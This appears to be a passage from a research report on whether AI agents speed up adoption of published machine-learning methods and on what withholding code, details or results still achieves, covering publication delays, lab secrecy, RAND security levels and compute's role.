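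A language model examined 540 of the models' submissions in TasteVal and found none that used a truly new component, and the human experts' submissions had none either. This limitation matters less for adopting published methods, because a developer who reimplements a paper already has the new idea and needs to adapt it to a different system. The better submissions did combine or modify known methods.

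*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker evidence that agents can pick good experiments in advance. Kanke gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing, and the models proposed and ranked 415 small follow-up experiments. A separate agent then attempted all of them. The models' first choices matched the judges' most valued experiment more often than random picks would. But there was no clear evidence that the rankings did better than taking the experiment each model wrote first.

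The two results are compatible because in TasteVal the model sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next one, while in *rTaste* it ranks all the experiments before seeing any results. Much of the model's efficiency in TasteVal may therefore come from learning quickly from results. If so, agents will help most where experiments are short, because a developer can then run many of them one after another. If each experiment takes two weeks, a developer can run only two rounds in a month, however well the agent interprets the results.

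### More papers competing for notice

Faster research can also lengthen the first stage. If agents help people produce more papers, developers have more to look through and may take longer to notice a method they could use. In the example of a change to how a model runs, tenfold faster implementation saves 18 days, but that whole saving would disappear if developers took 20 days to notice the method instead of 2.

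Developers already have far more papers than they can read carefully. Salunkhe and colleagues started from 3,414 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference that had a version on arXiv. If 1,000 relevant papers appear in a month and a team can examine 50, it examines 5% of them. If the number of papers doubles and the team's capacity stays the same, the share falls to 2.5%.

Agents could increase that capacity too, because a developer can have them test a paper before anyone reads it. At RECLAIM's average of $12.21 per run, one attempt at each of the 3,414 papers would cost about $42,000, which is well within the budget of a large laboratory. The actual cost would be higher, since RECLAIM left out the papers with the most expensive experiments.

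Testing every paper would still produce many false leads. Suppose that 30 of the 3,414 papers contain a method that would improve a developer's own system, and that an agent, after testing them all, recommends half of these and 5% of the others. The developer would get 15 useful methods and 169 useless ones, so only about 8% of the recommendations would be worth following. That is much better than choosing papers at random, where fewer than 1% would help, but someone would still have to run larger experiments to find the 15.

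A successful reproduction would not settle whether to adopt a method either, because the method can work exactly as its paper reports and still be no better than what a developer already uses. GRPO's original results on a small model did not persuade most developers, and a reproduction would only have confirmed those results.

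## What does withholding or delaying research still achieve?

Keeping a method's code secret still makes the method harder to rebuild, but less so now that agents can easily write research code. A developer protects the method better by withholding details that take a lot of work to guess, or by not revealing that the method works. Secrecy of any kind also makes the research harder to check.

A developer with a new result has four main choices:

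- **Publish in full.** EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B with its weights, training code and dataset.
- **Publish late.** DeepMind described Gopher a year after training it.
- **Publish the result without the recipe.** OpenAI announced o1 and its scores but explained the training only in general terms.
- **Say nothing.** A company can use a method privately for as long as nobody leaks it or finds it independently.

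Many developers choose something in between and publish a description without the code, as Google did with TurboQuant.

### Did delays slow rivals?

In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after it finished training the model, and could have published four months sooner. Cottier has low confidence in the GPT-3 estimate. The study also estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have delayed partly to better understand the possible harms of a powerful model before it became widely accessible.

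Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly. The case is stronger for GPT-3, because its publication changed what rivals did. Cottier's best guess is that publication brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If a paper in May 2020 still sped up rivals, the same paper in January would probably have sped them up by several months more. By the time DeepMind published Gopher, other companies had already announced models like GPT-3. Developers already knew such models were possible, so delaying Gopher's publication could only withhold lessons about training them.

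OpenAI also published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply when early users posted examples of it writing software. As with TurboQuant, most people noticed the work well after it became public. Cottier can't tell whether rival laboratories reacted to the paper, to the later publicity or to inside information, so it is unclear how much the quiet release slowed them.

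Keeping its training software secret gave OpenAI limited protection, because researchers at Nvidia published their own software for training very large models, and Meta and BigScience both used it. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used for AI, so it benefits when more people can train models on them. A laboratory's secrecy therefore fails if another capable company has a reason to publish the same thing.

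### How publication has changed

In 2022, Cottier found that developers of models like GPT-3 almost always published the design and training settings, even though five of the nine projects studied kept their training code private. Cottier suggested that publishing these details made the results more credible and helped attract researchers, who want recognition for their work. But Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more secretive each year, as their models became more valuable.

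Google DeepMind has reportedly become more secretive since then. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its review of papers. Managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google published that paper, which introduced the transformer, in 2017. These accounts all rely on the Financial Times's interviews, so they are good evidence that the policy changed but not of how many papers it affected.

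The secrecy extends well beyond DeepMind. Stanford University (2025) found in its latest transparency index that the whole industry is opaque about training data and training compute.

Companies may now release the models themselves sooner, though. In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. They think competition now pushes companies to release most models soon after training and testing them. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model publicly at first, but it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Outsiders can therefore learn what a model can do long before they learn how the company built it.

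### What it takes to keep a technique secret

A developer that keeps a technique private has to stop it from leaking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques or know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

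Insights are also hard to guard. A model's weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few secure servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. Some of the most important insights are short enough to give away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident.

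The report sets out five levels of security, each including the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders | Very small |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal separation of projects, no personal devices | Noticeable |
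| 4 | A state hacking operation with up to $10 million | Isolated networks, strict rules on foreign travel | Major |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | No remote work, housing on site | Severe |

The higher levels conflict with the way AI researchers now work. Level 4 rules out coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. Even an internal assistant may show an employee information from a project they have no permission to see. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures would improve security and slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown.

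Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret. They point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering skill. AI agents can supply some of that skill. Someone who overhears a rough description could have an agent try several versions of it, so a partial leak is probably more damaging than it was a few years ago.

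### Do companies have much to hide?

Buck and Anders doubt that leading AI companies have many important technical secrets. Buck's median guess is that the private information someone would get from working inside one would be about as useful as seeing everything outsiders will know 2.5 months from now, including rumours.

That number measures how useful the information is for making AI go well, not its commercial value. Buck already talks to company researchers regularly, so a developer with no such contacts could gain much more. Buck thinks employees' main advantage is knowing how companies train their models to behave safely, and that algorithms and network designs matter least.

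The post's main evidence for a lack of technical secrets is that open-weight models are close behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. But as Buck and Anders acknowledge, many of these developers probably train on the outputs of closed models, so they may be further behind in knowledge than in performance.

They also give examples of secrets that did matter. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better rules for balancing model size against training text before DeepMind published them in 2022. OpenAI also had an early version of the work behind o1 by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. Alibaba released a reasoning model 11 weeks after o1-preview. OpenAI may therefore have gained more time by keeping the result private than by withholding the method after announcing the result. We don't know when Alibaba started, so this comparison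 is only suggestive.

### Is computing power the real barrier?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much private knowledge matters. They collected results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

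The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)). The period effect captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect captures how much better one company's models do than others trained at the same time with the same compute. An effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(e/0.79). For example, the period effect for late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute.

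Compute mattered most among the leading models. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the leading models at the start and end of the period. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and differences between the companies 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, far more than any estimated advantage from better techniques.

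Techniques mattered much more for smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and private and shared advances contributed about equally to that drop. So a leak could help a small company build a good, inexpensive model, even if it might not help the company build the best one.

This study is better evidence about the importance of compute than about any one laboratory's secrets. The estimated developer effect for OpenAI is equivalent to about 10 times the compute of a small developer, but its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly 0.2 to 550 times. The compute figures for many closed models are outside estimates. A developer effect can also come from better data or engineers, not just secret methods. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and when they added ten, progress at the top depended somewhat less on compute.

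If compute is the main barrier, hiding a method for very large training runs affects only the few rivals with enough compute to use it, and they are also the most likely to discover it themselves. Secrecy could matter more for techniques that improve a finished model with little compute, because a small team can apply them to an open-weight model. These are also the techniques that agents can most easily help to rebuild and test.

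### What agents make harder to protect

Withholding code still gives some protection, because agents can't always rebuild a method from its description yet. Across the four agents in RECLAIM, 22% of attempts succeeded with the authors' code and 10% without it. Based on the average cost per attempt, each success cost about $55 with the code and $124 without it.

Missing code therefore more than doubled the cost of a successful reproduction, but the extra $69 would not deter a company. Papers that agents fail to reproduce even after many attempts are a more serious obstacle. RECLAIM can't show how common such papers are, because it gave each agent only one attempt.

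The difference between 22% and 10% may also overstate what withholding code achieves. Authors who don't release code may write less complete papers, and agents may have remembered fixes for released code, as Salunkhe and colleagues warn. Nobody has measured whether the gap is smaller for stronger models.

Withholding code already seems to make little difference in some cases. The agent in the Hans and Bilionis study matched nearly all the numerical results without the code, and outsiders quickly built TurboQuant without Google's code. Both cases involved fairly small experiments that gave quick feedback.

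Withholding details protects research better when those details are expensive to test. Suppose a paper omits three settings and each has five plausible values, giving 125 combinations. If each test costs $1, an agent can try them all for $125. If the settings matter only in a large model and each test costs $10,000, trying them all costs $1.25 million. A good researcher would need far fewer tests in either case, but each test would still cost 10,000 times as much for the large model.

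Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's published settings saved a developer copying the model in 2022 about $440,000 in computing, with a 90% range of $68,000 to $1.6 million. Agents that write code faster wouldn't remove the cost of finding such settings, although agents that choose experiments better could reduce it.

Training data can be hard to replace too. Cottier estimates that the lack of a suitable dataset delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks, with a 90% range of one to ten weeks. That project could use text from the internet, but data that a company has paid experts to write is probably harder to replace.

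Leaving out intermediate results could also hinder agents, because successful agents in RECLAIM used such results to check the parts they rebuilt. If a paper gives only a final score, an agent may not discover a mistake until it has finished the whole run.

### Safety research and error-checking

The details that help a rival copy a method also help other researchers find its mistakes. Without the code, for example, nobody in the ICML contest could have found the mismatch between one paper's training objective and its mathematics. Raff's failures to reproduce papers whose authors did not reply suggest that missing details can be just as damaging as missing code.

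Safety techniques can also spread faster when agents can rebuild them. If a laboratory publishes a better way to detect deceptive behaviour, a small developer could have an agent add it to its own system. This works only if the laboratory publishes enough detail. Buck and Anders say outsiders know very little about how leading companies train their models' character. Secrecy about training can therefore hold back safety work, even if the company meant only to protect its commercial advantage.

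Delays can also affect evidence about risks. Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model publicly, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing. DeepMind has also reportedly held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models and research that showed Google's own models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Both kinds of research would be relevant to someone choosing between the models.

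Publishing can still cause harm when attackers act on information faster than defenders do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update.

A company can also tell a government about a risk without publishing the technique behind it. Buck and Anders note that a California law, SB 53, requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. Such reports give officials some information without helping rivals copy the work, though they don't let independent researchers check it.

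Governments can do less to control a technique once its description is public. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt any already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would therefore apply mainly to techniques developers have kept private.
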